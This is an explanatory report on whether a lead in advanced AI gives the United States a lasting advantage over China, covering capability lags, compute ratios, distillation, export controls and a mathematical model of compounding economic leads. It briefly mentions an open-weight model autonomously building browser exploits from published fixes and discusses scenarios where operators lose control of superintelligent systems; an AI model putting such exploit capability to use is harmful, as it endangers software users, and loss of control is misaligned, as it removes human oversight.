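# Whether leading in advanced AI gives a nation an advantage, and how concentrated control of it can cause political failure

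## What it means to lead in AI, and the two questions that follow

Governments and AI companies often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, mainly the United States and China. On this view, the country that builds the most advanced systems first will gain a lasting economic and military advantage. Whether this is true matters for policy, because officials cite the race when they argue for controls on chip exports and faster permits for data centres. The claim is hard to test because a country can lead in several different things, and "the country" may mean a company, a government or a population.

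### What a frontier model is and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, so a single model can write prose and computer code, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of such systems and their risks, describes how developers make one. They first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed these examples to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights or parameters. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. People judge its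 answers, or software checks its solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the training procedure rewards the good ones. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. If the developer keeps the file and sells access over the internet, the model is closed-weight. This difference affects control because the owner of a closed model can raise its price, alter it or refuse a customer, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

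Training and running models both take compute, the computing power of the chips and the infrastructure around them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each problem, which takes more compute each time a model is used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. A developer therefore always needs a large stock of chips, and needs more as it gains customers.

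Few firms compete because building a leading system is so expensive. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the safety report's figures, which probably understate the cost of staying at the frontier. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. At that ratio, a newcomer that budgets only for the final run would cover about a tenth of the research compute it needs, unless it can learn from the leader which experiments to skip.

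Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes and more than nine times its level two years before. For models of the GPT-4 generation, Epoch AI put hardware at 47–67% of development cost, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. Although electricity is a small part of the cost, chips are useless without it, and a developer can buy chips faster than it can get a grid connection.

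### Leads in capability, in compute and in use

A lead here means the gap between the first country and the second. There are three kinds, each measured in its own unit.

A lead in capability concerns what the best models can do. Analysts usually state it as the number of months the second country takes to match what the first can do today. A lead in compute concerns chips and is best stated as a ratio. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. A lead in use concerns how much people, firms and public bodies do with the technology.

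A country can lead in compute and models without leading in use. The United States has most of the compute, and its best models are some months ahead of China's. Yet it ranks 21st in use in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), with 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1%, although it is not a contender at the frontier.

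Microsoft, which sells AI, infers use for its ranking from data on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. It counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who works with one all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Because of these limits, the figures are poor evidence on whether Americans use AI more than the Chinese do, but they are still good evidence that the country that leads in building AI can rank in the middle in using it.

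Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion. Diffusion through a country's own economy raises its lead in use, while diffusion to rival countries shrinks its lead in capability. A lead in use can also mean that other countries rely on a nation's technology. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as 80% of the world running on American technology and losing as 80% running on Chinese technology. Kahl and Mitre quote him in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which splits the contest into five parts: inventing the technology, bringing it into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, spreading it through the economy, supplying it to the rest of the world, and avoiding a race to cut corners on safety. They give the United States a narrow lead in invention and call its position in the other four far more precarious.

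Which kind of lead matters most depends on what people need AI for. Interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman compared frontier developers to makers of ever faster cars. A racing driver may need to go 500 miles an hour, but most drivers have no use for anything above 100. Similarly, the very best model matters in cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research. If Furman is right, a lead in capability matters a great deal to a security agency, but less and less to everyone else as ordinary models improve. The comparison would fail if the best models could do whole jobs that the second-best could not do at all, and Furman treats the question as open.

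### Whose lead it is

"America leads in AI" is shorthand for a handful of American companies leading in it. Their position does not automatically pass to the government or the public.

Kahl and Mitre report that American national security agencies do not get early access to the newest models, buy slowly and resist changes in how they work. Kahl and Mitre also think China's policy of fusing civilian and military development gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability. A country's companies could therefore have the best models while its government uses worse ones than the government of a rival that is behind overall.

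The population's position differs again. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes a significant gap in use between urban and rural counties. People can also benefit by owning part of a leading company, but even someone who uses its product every day may own no share of it. Furman pointed out to Sweet that the location of the frontier matters for market capitalisation, and so for who becomes rich as a part-owner.

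Control of advanced AI is concentrated when a few firms or officials decide who may use it, for what and on what terms. The term is not an accusation, since those few might decide well. At present, the ownership of chips is more concentrated than the development of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also calculates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, some of which also compete with them. This dependence gives the firms some influence over one another, but gives the public no direct influence over them.

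### How national advantage became a public argument

The race argument began as philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one project, whether a company's or a state's, built a machine far more intelligent than any human before anyone else came close. Bostrom argued that if progress at that point were fast enough, the project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.

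In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and held that, if progress accelerated fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems that can automate most human tasks. Kahl and Mitre describe an AI that could outthink the smartest humans, which is a much higher bar. Two officials who both want to be "first to AGI" may therefore mean different things.

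Amadori and colleagues call the position that Aschenbrenner represents the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research. The better system then improves faster, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its advantage to develop new weapons and defences, and can finally disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Each step depends on the one before it, and the whole argument assumes that the operators can keep such a system under control. Other experts reject that assumption and expect humanity to lose control. Still others doubt the argument at a much earlier step, and expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without giving anyone the means to overpower everyone else.

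Politicians took up the language of the race in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong model. Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". That July the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The plan departs from Aschenbrenner's argument by saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". This claim concerns scale and use, so it is closer to Sacks than to Bostrom, and it could be true even if nobody ever builds AGI.

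By June 2026, members of both parties at a congressional hearing had supported keeping the American lead in AI, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in an essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as the news site Semafor reported.

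Many of the people who say this stand to gain if others believe it. In a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That was a reason to fund Anthropic over other American companies, whatever it implied about China. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected the industry's praise when the plan appeared. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, welcomed the plan's mission to "win the AI race" by removing roadblocks. The chip designer Arm liked its help for data centres and exports. The claim may still be true, but because these people have an interest in it, there is reason to want evidence from other sources.

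### The two questions

Does being first secure an advantage for the country? A temporary benefit, or first-mover advantage, is plausible but would justify little. The strong claim requires a lead that is large enough to matter, slow to spread to rivals, and convertible into wealth or force. One version of this claim is Bostrom's. The other is economic, and the research organisation RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that compounds until the follower can no longer catch up.

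Even if leading in AI gives a country an advantage, can control by a few harm its own citizens? The race argument mostly leaves this question out. Amadori and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether a state that "wins" would remain stable internally. The United Nations panel warns that, with AI capabilities in so few hands, "authoritarian capture" could become possible and leaders could become less answerable to voters. Because the panel is warning about what could happen, the mechanism needs examining.

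Political failure here means a lasting loss of the public's ability to correct, replace or bargain with those who hold power. It begins when the people in charge can carry on regardless of what voters, customers or workers do. A bad decision alone is not political failure. If a government buys a faulty AI system for its welfare offices and loses the next election over it, the public has corrected the mistake.

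The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond to a failing organisation. They can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and vote to change it, which he called voice. At present an individual can easily leave an AI company, as Furman noted of users switching from Claude to ChatGPT, and a firm whose customers can leave has to treat them reasonably well. But a person can escape an employer's AI system only by changing jobs, and has only voice against the system the tax office has adopted, because they cannot switch away from it.

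## How large the present lead is and how quickly rivals catch up

Whether being first brings a country an advantage depends on how far ahead it is. Public measurements put the best American models roughly three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead in computing power is much larger, at least five to one by most counts. The lead in models is smaller in large part because American advances spread to rivals.

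### The gap in months

The lowest of these figures, about three months, comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka took each major open-weight model's score on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

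The figure depends heavily on the date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will drop when the next strong open-weight model appears. On 23 October, when customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro online, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Seventeen days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A correct reading of the charts could therefore have suggested in late October that China had almost caught up and in mid-November that it had fallen back.

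Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. The lag at launch falls to about 52 days if it is counted from the day customers could first use Kimi K3.1 Pro rather than the day its weights came out. Some Chinese companies may also have better models that they keep closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American lead comes entirely from companies that do not publish their weights.

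Over a longer period, the lag has risen and fallen without an obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, while its earlier calculation gave three months.

In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some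 of these scores rest on only a few tests.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar answer from its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on narrow hacking tasks, and one from the previous November on longer attacks against simulated networks. That made the gap four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched an American model from June on three new and better-defended networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, so the lag was again about five months.

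The choice of tests may explain part of the spread between three months and seven. *How far behind are open models?* collected about 110 results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. This is likely because developers tune their models to the public tests or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, public tests tend to understate the lag.

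Better tests cannot remove the uncertainty created by unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public. Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. It is probably larger, because American companies have more compute for experiments and have already withheld a model with dangerous hacking skills, but this is a guess.

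### The gap in computing power

Estimates of compute start from physical evidence. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite photographs of the site and identified the cooling units on and around its buildings. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three of them appeared to be running. The signs of operation included vapour above a cooling tower in one image and, in another, the coloured "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave.

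Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the share could be from 3% to 12% if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none nearly as big as Colossus 2.

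Two buildings are too small a sample for comparing two countries, and broader counts give different ratios. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November, tracked AI chips since 2022 and report that 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare what Nvidia and Huawei will make this year.

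| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, 2026 | about 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers | 5 to 1 | United Nations panel |
| AI compute installed since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |

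The first ratio is low because it includes buildings full of ordinary servers, but it shows that China is much closer in electricity and construction than in chips. The last ratio is high because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use American chips. Seven to one is probably the most useful figure for comparing the computing power inside each country, though it leaves out the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

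### Why the months and the ratios disagree

According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If American capacity grows at that rate, a country with a seventh as much is about two years behind the United States (solving 2.5^*t* = 7 for *t*). A country with one twenty-fifth as much is about three and a half years behind, which is close to the four years by which Somala and Bye think Huawei trails. So China is two to four years behind in chips and three to seven months behind in models.

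The second number is so much smaller for three reasons. Capability rises slowly with compute. Each further step takes several times as many chips as the last, so a seventh of the chips does not mean a model a seventh as good. A country's total also matters less than what one developer can gather for one project. And the leader spends most of its research compute finding out what works, as Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI show, so a follower who learns the answers from someone else can skip some of that work.

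The shortage of chips matters more once the model exists, because every use of it takes compute. A country with a seventh as many chips as the leader may train a nearly equal model but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

### How a lead leaks

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to learn from the leader. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and developers everywhere built on it. Companies now publish less about their best models, but news that a method works still helps a rival decide which experiments to pay for.

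Employees who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. In most cases these moves probably narrow the gaps between American companies, and they reduce the national lead only when someone goes to work abroad.

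Theft of a model's weights would be the fastest kind of leak, because the thief would get the product of billions of dollars of research and draw level with the victim that day. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, includes such a theft by China. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would start to fall behind again as soon as the victim finished a better one. Nobody can say how many months rivals currently gain from theft or from staff changing employers, since companies that lose or gain secrets have little reason to announce it.

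There is more public evidence on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never sees the stronger model's weights, but it gets worked examples that would be expensive to buy from human experts. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines. Anthropic has a stake in the issue because it sells access to the models in question and wants the government to act against the practice, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint.

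There is dispute over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro was a clear improvement even though it came out after American companies had tightened their defences. This is decent evidence that Chinese models do not depend wholly on distillation. Distillation may still help, however, because the tighter defences were only a few months old and Moonshot could have used outputs that it or others had collected earlier.

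Releasing a model's weights openly makes its capabilities available to everyone at once. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked backwards from the fixes to build successful attacks on six recent versions of the browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome. Attacks like these used to require rare expertise or privileged access to a frontier model. Capabilities may spread less this way in future, since Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed.

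Falling costs reduce a lead more slowly but are harder to stop. As chips and training methods improve, a model that needed the world's largest cluster one year needs a smaller one the next, and eventually the follower can afford to train it. Users also benefit from the lower prices. The leader can respond only by moving on to something that is still too expensive for the follower.

### What holds a lead

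Chips are the part of AI that cannot be copied over the internet, which is why American policy concentrates on them. Three successive administrations have restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Somala and Bye explain that the restriction on machines limits chip performance, which depends on how densely a manufacturer can pack transistors. The densest chips need advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with light. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy these machines, and China's own versions probably will not arrive until after 2030. Huawei's main chip for 2026 therefore has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. Huawei will also make only about 1.5 million chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 6 million.

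Huawei can partly compensate for this. It can build larger chips, although these have more defects, and it can design them for less precise arithmetic, which is adequate for AI models. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 for Nvidia's fastest links, although communication is slower between chips that are far apart. From 2030 it hopes to stack layers of circuits, which Nvidia expects to do in 2028. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will almost certainly not close the gap by 2030 and will probably stay about four years behind.

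The export controls on chips have large gaps, and Anthropic lists the main ones. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

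A more basic objection is that chip controls push China to build its own chip industry and to use the chips it has more efficiently. Anthropic answers that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls, and that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments and therefore many chips. Both answers seem right but incomplete, because efficient methods are among the things that leak most easily once someone has found them.

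Money is the next barrier. The Chinese technology company Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Revenue from customers pays for some of this. Customers also provide feedback, and *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on it. A company that publishes its model for others to run doesn't get most of that feedback.

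A lead would be most secure if AI sped up AI research. If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, the gap can grow by itself, as in RAND's account of a decisive economic advantage. Claude Fable 5.2 may be an early sign of this. It scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating the previous record by five points and exceeding the trend since late 2024. Bogaart and colleagues write that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but caution that this score is a single data point.

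Faster progress would also make months a less reliable measure of a lead. If the leader's progress becomes twice as fast and a follower stays four months behind, the leader's models improve twice as much in those four months. The difference in what the two countries' models can do therefore grows, even though the lag stays the same. If the new methods leak, however, the follower speeds up too.

### Whether the lead can last

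In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the durable lead assumption. He criticises governments that drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that AI is software and spreads quickly, so these governments give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. The main figure he cites is the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

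That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The zero point of such a rating is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between two ratings has no fixed meaning. The thirteen months also end in early 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, when the gap was smallest according to *How far behind are open models?* The gap did not go on shrinking to zero, but Abiri's argument only needs the lag to be a matter of months, and it is three to seven months.

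Anthropic believes the lead could become much longer. It argues that if the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and stops distillation, it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for models comparable to those American companies release in 2028. The company reasons that Chinese developers have the talent but lack the compute, and have kept up only by getting round the controls.

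A government could follow both Abiri's advice and Anthropic's, since Abiri objects to removing safety rules and Anthropic wants to add trade rules. They also use "lead" in different senses. American companies have kept any particular capability to themselves for only a few months, which supports Abiri. But they have stayed ahead for years by producing new capabilities as the old ones spread, and Anthropic wants to extend that lead.

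The disagreement is over how much of the follower's progress depends on the loopholes. For Anthropic's forecast to be right, the lag must grow several times over within two years. The United States has had a large advantage in chips for years, yet Raschka's lags at launch have mostly stayed between two and six months. Anthropic can fairly reply that the loopholes were open all that time, so nobody has seen what strict controls would do. But that makes the forecast a prediction about an untried policy, from a company that would profit from that policy. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a small piece of evidence against the forecast. If the lag rose past nine months after real enforcement, especially on tests with secret questions, that would be much stronger evidence for it.

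China may also care less about this lag than the United States does. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers put more of their effort into efficient models, widespread adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because of government policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are more interested in these other aims. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence the most important front, accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster.

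## When a technical lead becomes a lasting economic advantage

A lead of three to seven months matters little if rivals keep catching up. It would matter a great deal if it widened by itself, or if the leading country used it to become permanently richer. The most detailed attempt to work out when this would happen is a mathematical model from RAND, in which a small lead can grow into overwhelming economic dominance, mostly when AI speeds up its own improvement. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from past industrial revolutions that a country gains from using a technology widely, whoever invented it. So far the economic data fit Ding's view better. The United States leads in building AI, but AI has not yet raised American productivity much.

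### Leads that fade and leads that feed on themselves

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economies, a leader and a follower, that compete once AGI exists. AGI here means AI that can do every job a person can do. The leader begins with a temporary head start. The follower then narrows the gap through imitation and investment, while feedback inside the leader's economy widens it. If the feedback is stronger, the leader has a decisive economic advantage, and no policy that the follower can afford restores the balance in time to matter. The initial size of the lead doesn't determine whether it grows or fades.

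In each economy, people and AI systems work with capital such as factories and vehicles. The gap in income per person is:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

The symbol Δ means the leader's value minus the follower's. Income per person is y, capital per worker is κ, and x is technology, meaning how much each unit of work produces. Labour is z, which counts both people and the AI working alongside them. Capital's share of income is α, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. All the gaps are natural logarithms, so 0 means the two economies are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

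Sytsma calculates z as ln(1 + ηa), where a is the number of AI agents per human worker and η is an agent's productivity compared with a person's. If a country has one agent for every two workers, and each agent is as productive as a person, the country has 1.5 times the labour it would have without AI.

Suppose the leader's technology is 20% better than a rival's and its AI gives it 10% more labour. Its income per person is at first about 21% higher. Better technology and more labour also make new factories and equipment more profitable, so investors build more of them. Once this extra capital is in place, the income gap is 32%.

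The gaps then change from year to year. In these equations h is hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run AI:

yearly change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tries |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
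| λx | How fast a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
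| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | An AI agent's productivity compared with a person's | 1 to 16 |

The technology equation combines imitation, which makes λx negative, with learning from use. If λ is −0.14, imitation alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. Developers learn only from AI that people run, so the equation uses the smaller of the gaps in intended deployment and hardware. In the deployment equation, better technology encourages wider use until the leader runs short of hardware, and τ then reduces deployment. The hardware equation describes a country that spends part of its extra income on data centres.

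In one version of the model, capital adjusts almost immediately. In the other, the gap in capital moves towards the gap in income only as fast as old equipment wears out, at 7–12% a year. Slow adjustment delays the leader's gains but cannot reverse a lead in technology and deployment that is already growing.

### Two ways for a lead to grow

Once the head start has ended, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and the outcome depends on the feedback. If hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, the lead still grows when

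βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and wider use produces the data and experience that improve the technology (β). The product on the right measures how fast the two gaps close by themselves. Both λs are negative, so their product is a positive threshold that the feedback has to exceed. If λx were positive instead, the right side would be negative and any lead would grow.

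If hardware is scarce, wider use requires more data centres, and the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A technical lead can become a lasting economic advantage when the leading country spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it, and so earns still more. A chip shortage does not necessarily help the follower, since the richer country can pay to overcome its own shortage first.

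Sytsma gives parameter values for four illustrative cases. The "scaling wall" is a world where progress stalls and leads fade quickly, and the "intelligence explosion" is one where AI speeds up its own improvement. Putting those values into the two conditions gives these results:

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: lead fades |
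| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead grows | 0.01 against 0.015: lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02: lead grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: lead grows | 0.015 against 0.005: lead grows |

The stable gap is the most instructive of these because its outcome depends on the supply of hardware. With enough chips, the logarithm of the gap grows by about 13% a year. If chips are scarce, the gap shrinks, but so slowly that halving it takes about 32 years. Mathematically, this gap eventually closes, but it persists throughout Sytsma's 20-year chart without exploding, and politicians would probably consider it a lasting lead.

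In the development flywheel, the ratio between the two economies is squared about every year if hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years if it is scarce. A twofold lead therefore becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold.

That second result relies on a μ of 0.1, which Sytsma equates with putting 10% of gross domestic product (GDP) into AI hardware every year, a wartime level of effort. The United States now spends about 2.5% of GDP on data centres and their equipment, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). At a μ of 0.025, the lead in the development flywheel case would fade once hardware ran short. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects American spending of about 3.6% of GDP a year over 2025–2032, larger relative to the economy than the railway or electrification booms. That is almost exactly the point at which the lead in the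 development flywheel case stops fading and starts growing. For the stable gap, that point is 6.4%. These comparisons are rough because μ measures how hardware responds to an income gap, and a country can also build on borrowed money. They suggest that reinvestment alone would sustain a lead only with much heavier spending than today's or very strong learning from use.

### What the simulations found

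Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters. Sytsma bases λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones and λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build, but describes β and ρ as "entirely without empirical precedent". Sytsma therefore runs the model 4,000 times, drawing a random value for every uncertain parameter each time. The leader's head start, the period in which it pulls ahead for reasons outside the model, lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, so it differs from the lag between American and Chinese AI models.

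The lead fades in about 20% of the model's runs, or slightly more with slow capital. The leader ends up at least a hundred times richer per person after 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% with a 24-month head start and fast capital. To open a gap that large from equality, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the lead is growing but stays below a hundredfold. The leader in those runs is on average only 30% richer at the end, so the model seldom produces a gap between modest and hundredfold.

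A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly changes how often the lead fades. Whether a lead is self-reinforcing therefore matters more than whether it is three months or two years.

In 96% of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, AI speeds up its own progress (a positive λx). Those runs take about ten years on average. Nearly all the others depend on reinvestment in hardware, and they take longer. Only two of the 4,000 runs reach a hundredfold gap through the development flywheel alone. As the leader deploys more AI, it usually runs short of hardware first, and growth then depends on how much more hardware it can build.

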